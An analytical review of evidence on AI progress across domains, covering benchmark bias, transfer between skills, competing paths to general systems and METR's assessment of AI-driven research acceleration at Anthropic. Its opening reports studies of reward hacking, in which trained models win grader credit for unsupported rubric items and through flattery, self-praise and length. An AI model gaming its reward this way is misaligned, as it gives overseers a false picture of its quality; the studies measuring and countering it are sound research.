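Rubric-based training can also reward false progress. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one model as the grader during training and three stronger models to check its grades. With a weaker grader, the share of newly credited rubric items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

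Even the stronger grader didn't solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more items but were less accurate and less concise. This is the more worrying result, because a better grader can't enforce requirements that are missing from the rubric.

Other researchers have found graders rewarding flattery, self-praise and length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every step to make such tricks less useful.

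Developers can use more than one kind of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes separate reward systems for tasks with and without a checker, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. Reinforcement learning can therefore be applied to hard-to-score work, but the rewards take more resources to produce and stop tracking quality sooner.

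### Missing data in robotics and the laboratory

Robots have far fewer examples to learn from than language models had. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest reported dataset for training general-purpose robots held about one year of experience. Such data must combine video with the robot's movements, and people usually produce it by repeatedly guiding a robot through a task such as folding a towel.

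If robot data grew at a constant rate of one year of data per year, matching the language data would take 100,000 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 17 years. Both estimates assume that robots need as much data as language models, which nobody has shown.

Robots that walk or fly and robots that handle objects both lack real-world data, but simulation works much better for walking and flying. Goldberg explains that gripping depends on friction, tiny deformations and changing points of contact, which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but this doesn't make up for the missing data because software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.

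Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded at 89.4% of the simulated tasks in RLBench but only 12% of household tasks. The household tasks may be harder, so the gap may reflect task difficulty as well as the simulator's errors.

Robots already at work could supply some of the missing data. Ambi Robotics gathered 22 years of robot experience in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded the company and so has a commercial interest in this solution. Experience with packages also may not help a robot cook, but the example shows that companies can collect data much faster once a robot is useful enough to sell.

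In laboratory science, the main obstacle is often how long results take. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test. Protein structure was an exception because laboratories had already done the slow work and put the results in a shared archive. Many other biological questions have no such archive. Faster laboratory robots would help with some of them, but drug trials would still have to wait for patients' diseases to progress.

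### Which benchmarks exist

Some of the apparent advantage of checkable domains may come from researchers' preference for benchmarks that are easy to score and likely to show progress soon. Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade satisfy the first four of the five properties, and he treats the fact that they were solved quickly as support for the law. This support is weak, because benchmarks that are almost all checkable can't show whether other tasks improved more slowly.

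*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. The table shows three neglected fields in which most of the work is digital.

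| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

These fields have so few examples for reasons that a lack of computers can't explain. Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. Training has a similar bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says most of its tasks were chosen partly because a program could score them.

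Cost also pushes researchers towards short tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, which implies a rate of more than $300 an hour. At the $50-an-hour minimum that Lee gives for METR's programmers, it would cost $160,000, which is still a lot for a small research group.

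The same selection affects estimates of how fast AI is improving overall. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR also warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Benchmark selection can't explain the whole pattern. DeepSeek's results changed with the reward within a single training programme, and no benchmark is needed to see that robots struggle with household objects. For management and much of law, however, there is too little evidence to say whether progress is slow or just unmeasured.

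### How to tell the explanations apart

For a fair test, researchers could choose tasks at random from many occupations, regardless of how easy they are to score and in proportion to the hours people spend on them, and fix the list before running any model. They would then divide the tasks into those a program could check and those it couldn't, and match the two groups on how long the tasks take people and how well the oldest model does on them. Experts who didn't know which model had produced which answer would grade all the answers.

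Researchers could test whether easy checking speeds up progress by having people grade older and newer models on two groups of tasks, one easy to check and one hard to check. If it does, newer models should improve more on the easily checked tasks. If the difference between domains comes from the choice of benchmarks, models should improve at about the same rate on both groups. Many older models are still available, so researchers could measure several years of progress at once.

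The test would not show whether some domains advance faster because their work can be checked or because developers give checkable work more attention. Separating these explanations would require a training experiment. Researchers could pick a hard-to-score task, build a reliable checker for it, and train two copies of a model on the same examples with the same compute, using the checker's reward for only one copy. If experts then preferred that copy's work on new tasks, the checker would have caused the improvement.

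## Whether ability in one domain carries over to others

Fast progress on tasks that a program can check would matter far more if it also made models better at other work. Benchmark scores can show whether models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others, but not whether training in one domain caused improvement in another. Researchers also run training experiments to test for this causal effect, which is called transfer.

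### From many benchmarks to one number

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, where 1 means the two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the two medians, but the rest supports the order given here.) Rankings on one benchmark therefore predict rankings in other categories nearly as well as rankings in the same category.

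The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement to give each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

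Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Suppose they take three benchmarks, each with a slope of 3:

| Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 88% |
| 3.5 | 1% | 7% |

The two models are 0.88 units apart in every row, but only the middle benchmark separates them clearly.

The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known scores. It requires some models to have been tested on more than one benchmark. If those models' scores show that a new benchmark is 0.5 units harder than an old one, a model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is about 0.5 units more capable than one that scores 50% on the old benchmark, even if neither model has been tested on both.

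Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The capability score it gave each model also closely tracked METR's time horizon. The current index uses Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

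The formula fits well for one so simple. But it assumes that each model has only one capability, so the index can't test that assumption.

### How much a single factor explains

Factor analysis is a better test. It identifies a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced the pattern in a table of scores. Psychologists developed it for human mental tests, where the first factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

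In 2026, several studies applied factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, to AI models' test scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used the same company's scores but covered more models than Zhu did. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores from developers and outside testers. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) examined tests of what a robot needs to understand, such as where there is room to put an object down.

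| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Explained by first factor | After adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Not reported |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 55.2% | Not reported |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu's are shares of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, while the others are shares of all the variation. Zhu also counts some models more than once, at different settings. And a single factor tends to explain more when there are fewer benchmarks. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain about 20% of the variation across five of them, but only about 8% across twelve.

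A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), also found a strong general factor. It analysed more than 4,000 openly available models, many of them variants of the same few. One general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the scores best. Larger models did better overall, but gains from size on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another.

### What the single number leaves out

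Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a general component explained about half of the variation in its data. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at understanding video and at the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

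Ho and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Zhu measured how much is lost by summarizing a model's ability as one number. A model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores on four tests of professional or multi-step work, while three factors explained 81%. This modest improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted these scores less well.

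Some abilities may be almost unrelated to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing item in a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. That figure is based on about ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7.

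The largest gap in this evidence is specialised systems. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for a model to enter the index and warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain. Stockfish, for example, is not in the sample, though it would be the best chess player there and cannot answer chemistry questions. The correlations therefore describe models built to do many things, and are little evidence of whether skill in one domain must come with skill in others.

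People don't fit on the single scale either. According to the formula, the test-taker with the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. But people do much better than many models on tests presented as pictures, while the best models far outscore most people on science exams. An index with several abilities can account for this by giving each test-taker a separate number for, say, visual puzzles and scientific knowledge, but it needs more data. With so many scores missing, quite different sets of abilities can fit the results about equally well. Epoch AI has taken a simpler approach and published separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics.

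### Why correlation is not transfer

Two skills can be strongly correlated without having anything to do with each other. Suppose four companies each release a model every year, and they spend more each year on training in both chess and summarising contracts. These invented scores give chess first and contracts second:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
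| 1 | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| 2 | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 3 | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |

In this example, the correlation between chess and contract scores is exactly zero among models from the same year. Across all 12 models it is 0.91, and a single component explains 96% of the variation. The scores correlate across years because newer models are better at both tasks, not because chess training improved contract scores.

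Release date accounts for some of the real correlation, but probably not all of it. In Krakauer's data, every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated after adjusting for date. Zhu's estimate of the date's effect is very uncertain. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 15 points, but the interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Model size also contributes to the correlation. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, leaving much of it unexplained.

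Correlations adjusted for the trend over time don't measure transfer either. If transfer is one reason newer models are better at everything, subtracting the trend also removes that effect of transfer. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in resources, since a company with more computing power and data can train its models more extensively in every domain than a rival can in the same year.

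Comparing only models released close together avoids some of these problems but leaves very small samples. Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that reasoning models are more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish it.

Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence, though companies might buy such data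 even if it also helped in other domains. If abilities don't transfer, developers have to pay for each improvement separately.

### Training on games and testing on mathematics

A network with many skills doesn't necessarily transfer ability between them. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used the same trained network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating examples of each task, so it could have learned each skill without help from the others. Showing transfer requires changing the training in one domain and measuring the effect in another.

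In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. Each model played against a copy of itself that improved along with it, and the only reward was the result of the game. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science or general knowledge.

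| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to use knowledge that the base models already had. The smallest model also gained 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This fits the same explanation, because the exam covers subjects such as law and chemistry, which tic-tac-toe doesn't teach.

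Before training, the smallest model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than the 24.5% won by random moves. It was probably failing to give legal moves in the required form. Training it to work through a problem and then state a valid answer would help on almost any test.

Better formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because imitation should also teach formatting, and self-play worked better than imitation on all five models. The opponent also mattered. Training against random moves failed, and training against a fixed opponent brought smaller gains than self-play, which levelled off once the model had learned to exploit that opponent.

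Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning patterns in the models' games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values, which is useful in poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with a general habit carrying over better than a specialised technique, though they don't show that the habit caused the higher scores.

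In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on visual games. It learned to choose moves in Snake and to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The table compares this game-trained model with MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics.

| Test | Original model | Trained on games | Trained on mathematics |
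|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| GeoMath (geometry) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| Geometry3K | 45.6 | 63.3 | 3.8 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

Xie and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have had the same effect. Training on Snake raised the model's average score over mathematics, geometry and block scenes from 49.1 to 62.3. Training with random moves marked as correct raised it only to 49.4, so the model must have been learning something from the game. Training the model to imitate the right moves in the same data lowered the average to 47.2 and the mathematics score to 38.0.

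The gain in mathematics was small and depended heavily on hints in the Snake training prompts, which suggested ways of thinking such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. The mathematics score rose from 47.7 to 49.4 with these hints but only to 48.0 without them, so the games may have contributed less to the gain than the hints did.

The much larger gain on scenes of blocks remained without the hints. It also remained when the model trained on written descriptions of the Snake board without pictures. The model then scored 80.1, compared with 82.6 when it trained on both. It can't have learned to see better from text alone, so it probably learned to reason more carefully about what it could already see.

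The game-trained model's total score on Atari games it hadn't trained on also rose, from 1,253 points to 2,251. But 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man, while the score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0 and the score in Pong didn't change.

The two studies used different games and found effects in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. Neither trained a model with more than eight billion parameters. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason through mathematics problems, gained least in *SPIRAL*, so a frontier model might gain very little from games this simple.

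### Mathematics training tested on other tasks

Xie and colleagues report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry. That lead comes entirely from Geometry3K, where MM-Eureka's score fell from 45.6 to 3.8 after training on mathematics. It is more likely that MM-Eureka gave its answers in a form the grader didn't accept than that it lost its ability in geometry, especially since its GeoMath score rose. On GeoMath, it scored higher than the game-trained model.

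Except on Geometry3K, training on mathematics and training on games had similar effects. Both greatly improved scores on scenes of blocks but made little difference on university subjects or general vision. Other versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained for reasoning did worse on university subjects than the original, which scored 45.7. OpenVLThinker scored 38.5 and VLAA-Thinker 40.1.

DeepSeek-R1's training stage for checkable tasks had similarly uneven effects, raising one chat score and lowering another.

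### Whether language training helps in other domains

Transfer from language could matter more than transfer from games, because developers have far more text than data on robot movements or laboratory results. A fair test would be more direct than the available comparisons. It would train two otherwise identical systems on the same robot or game data, one starting from a language model and the other from random settings.

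In *SPIRAL*, the base model won 18.7% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games. The model trained on three of those games won 59.5%, and an instruction-trained model that the researchers hadn't trained on the games won 57.6%. General assistant training therefore raised the win rate almost as much as practice at the games did. But general-purpose models are still far from the frontier in chess, where engines that learned nothing from text far outplay them.

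For robots, the evidence is mostly correlational. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability with language and images from nine benchmarks unrelated to robots. This estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the main component of the robot-related scores. Removing the effect of general ability cut the average correlation between the robot-related tests from 0.487 to 0.250, so it accounts for about half of that correlation. But in these tests, a model answers questions or points to places in an image. A robot could still drop a glass even if the model correctly identified the glass and the best place to grip it.

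In the natural sciences, language training seems to help with reading, planning and coding, but AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast made their predictions without it.

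## Which domain general systems will come from: the arguments

Training in one domain only partly improves ability in others, so it may matter which domain developers start from. Researchers disagree about which domain will produce the first general system, and some also interpret the question differently.

### What it means to emerge from a domain

A general system could come from a domain in three senses: its training data could come from there, researchers could have developed its training method there, or it could have first outperformed skilled people at tasks there. AlphaGo Zero came from games in all three senses. It learned from games of Go it played against itself, researchers had developed its training method on games, and it could only play Go.

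The leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from different domains depending on whether they are judged by training data, method or first tasks. Judged by training data, they come mainly from language, because they began by predicting text. Their method comes partly from games, where reinforcement learning with an automatic score had its best-known early successes. Judged by first tasks, they come from mathematics and software. An OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but none of the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 did any of its staff's tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

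Even training data doesn't clearly show which domain a general system comes from. During reinforcement learning, a model writes the answers it learns from, as R1-Zero did. If developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for predicting text, much of the training consists of mathematics and code that the models wrote themselves, but developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the two.

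People who expect general systems to come from language are usually making a claim about the training data. Those who favour learning from experience are making a claim about the training method, and those who expect AI to automate its own research are making a claim about which tasks it will do first. Because these claims are about different things, all three could be true of the same system.

### Language models with tools and other inputs

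OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all extending language models with images, tools and longer tasks. The argument that this will produce a general system has three premises:

1. Text records so much of what people know and do that a model trained to predict it gains broad abilities.
2. Developers can add other inputs and tools to such a model more cheaply than they can build a new system for each domain.
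3. They can also add whatever is still missing without replacing the language model.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, since single models now set records in software, office work, vision and science. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview in the AI publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that making language models larger will stop working soon. The second premise is well supported for software tools, such as a chess engine that a model can run. It is weaker for robots, because no existing tool can grip a glass reliably.

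The main objection is to the third premise. Developers freeze a language model's parameters after training, so a month of use at a company teaches the model nothing permanent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that progress now depends on new research. According to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, even Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected in January 2026 to need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning or better memory.

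Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to change its parameters to learn, because it can keep notes or reread its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 this way, although it did much worse with notes alone. But those games are short, and nobody has shown that notes are enough to learn a job as an employee does over years. If the solution turns out to be a new kind of network, people could disagree about whether the result was still a language model.

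### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect general systems to come from that method rather than from a particular domain. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), they and two colleagues argued that an agent that learned to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would develop all the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger needs sight to find nuts, motor skill to crack them, memory to find the ones it has stored and social sense to mislead other squirrels about where those are. They argued that these abilities don't have to be trained separately, because they all serve the same goal.

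Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the squirrel, but *Reward Is Enough* doesn't say how much experience an artificial agent would need.

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes a more practical case, based on three premises. The first is that human data is running out as a source of progress, because developers have already used most of the best of it and it contains only what people already know. The second is that agents can get past this limit by learning from the results of their own actions over months or years. The third is that the world supplies enough rewards to learn from, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, that people don't have to judge every answer.

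Their strongest example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify the ones that worked. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 also support the second premise, but they weaken the first, because models that started from human text went beyond what any person knew.

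Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. The company plans to build a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", according to a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it hired six senior people in September, several of them from DeepMind, and gave them the title of co-founder.

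Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. If they are right about complexity, an agent trained only in simulated worlds would still have a lot to learn outside them, and success in games would be weak evidence of how quickly it could learn there.

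Ineffable's aim of starting from nothing goes further than the evidence in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, because AlphaProof began with human proofs and R1-Zero with a model trained on a great deal of text. The hard part is getting the first reward. Two programs that play Go at random will produce a winner, but a program that writes random symbols will almost never prove an interesting theorem. Computer Weekly notes that trial and error has worked in closed systems such as Go and StarCraft but remains unproven for scientific discovery in general.

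A possible reply is that an agent could start with easy tasks and work up. The joint announcement describes a path from "elementary motor skills" to intellectual breakthroughs, and self-play in Go works similarly because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Outside games, though, somebody has to find or build that sequence of tasks. There is now good evidence that learning from reward can take a system past human examples, but the evidence that a system can do without them altogether still comes almost entirely from games.

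### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. LeCun repeated this in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Others have moved in the same direction. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who researched language models for more than seven years and came to feel that the work was leading nowhere.

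LeCun argues that a general system must predict what will happen in the physical world, including the effects of its own actions, and that text contains too little of the knowledge this requires. Most current models learn to predict every word or pixel. LeCun instead proposes a design called JEPA, which converts its input into a more abstract summary and predicts the next summary. Such a model should predict that a cup sliding off a table will fall, without having to predict the exact pattern of light on the cup.

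People who make this argument often cite driving. The Transformer overview gives the case of a learner in Florida who needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence. At 30 miles an hour, that would be 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, whose cars have to be much safer than a new driver. A teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move before driving, but this is the kind of knowledge that LeCun wants a model to have.

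LeCun argues that text is too small a source by comparing a language model with a child. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the figures. A typical model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes in total, which the article rounds to nearly 100. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun uses 30 trillion tokens instead, which would bring the text to 90 terabytes.

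This comparison is weaker evidence for LeCun's approach than it seems. A child's lead of 1.3 to 1.9 times is small, and most of those bytes are repetition because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Developers also have plenty of video. YouTube holds 35,000 years of it, about 19,000 times a four-year-old's waking hours. But developers lack data that connects what a robot sees to what it does, and counting bytes doesn't measure that. The better evidence is that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 model followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

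The strongest objection to LeCun's argument is what language models have done since he began making it. Xataka quotes him as saying that a language model has a gigantic memory but doesn't invent new solutions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, and the open problems that OpenAI's models solved the same year, show that this is wrong. LeCun's position in October 2026 was narrower. IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆* reports him telling an audience in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much less predictable.

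The narrower claim fits the slow progress of robots, and LeCun may well be right about them, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion about general systems. A general system has to match people across most cognitive tasks, and much of law, accounting and software involves no physical skill. Supporters of world models reply that office work also requires predicting the effects of actions, for example when somebody breaks a goal such as entering a new market into steps. They suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they predict these effects badly. But METR has found that language models are completing longer and longer tasks.

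### AI that automates AI research

Another argument gives software a special role, even if skill at software doesn't carry over to anything else. It has four premises:

1. Building better AI consists largely of writing software and running experiments.
2. Models that are good at this work make AI progress faster.
3. The faster progress produces better models, which speed it up again, before any bottleneck stops the process.
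4. The resulting research also improves AI in domains where progress has been slow.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defends a version of this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI's growing ability to build its successors now drives much of the field's progress. The first premise is the least controversial, and there is now some direct evidence for the second.

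### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw figures on training, compute and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and did about 15 interviews. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

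The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

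METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that use. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

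Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

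The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for extra precautions once AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before it. In August Anthropic said the increase was less than twofold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated an increase of 1.97 times from the company's private figures. The uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than its distance from two. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has reached the threshold.

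### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of the rise came from Claude Mythos, which had a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such a run usually brings a one-off jump, and Ord puts the acceleration at about 1.4 times after allowing for it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can use the unpublished evidence to answer Ord.

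nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic's could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

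METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez says METR thinks these causes can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without help from agents, so persistence alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause. METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic partly catching up. The redacted evidence may settle the question. Based on the public evidence, AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

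### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose better methods and growth in training compute each used to contribute 50 points of progress a year. If compute still contributes 50, methods must contribute 150 to double the total to 200, three times as much as before.

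Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

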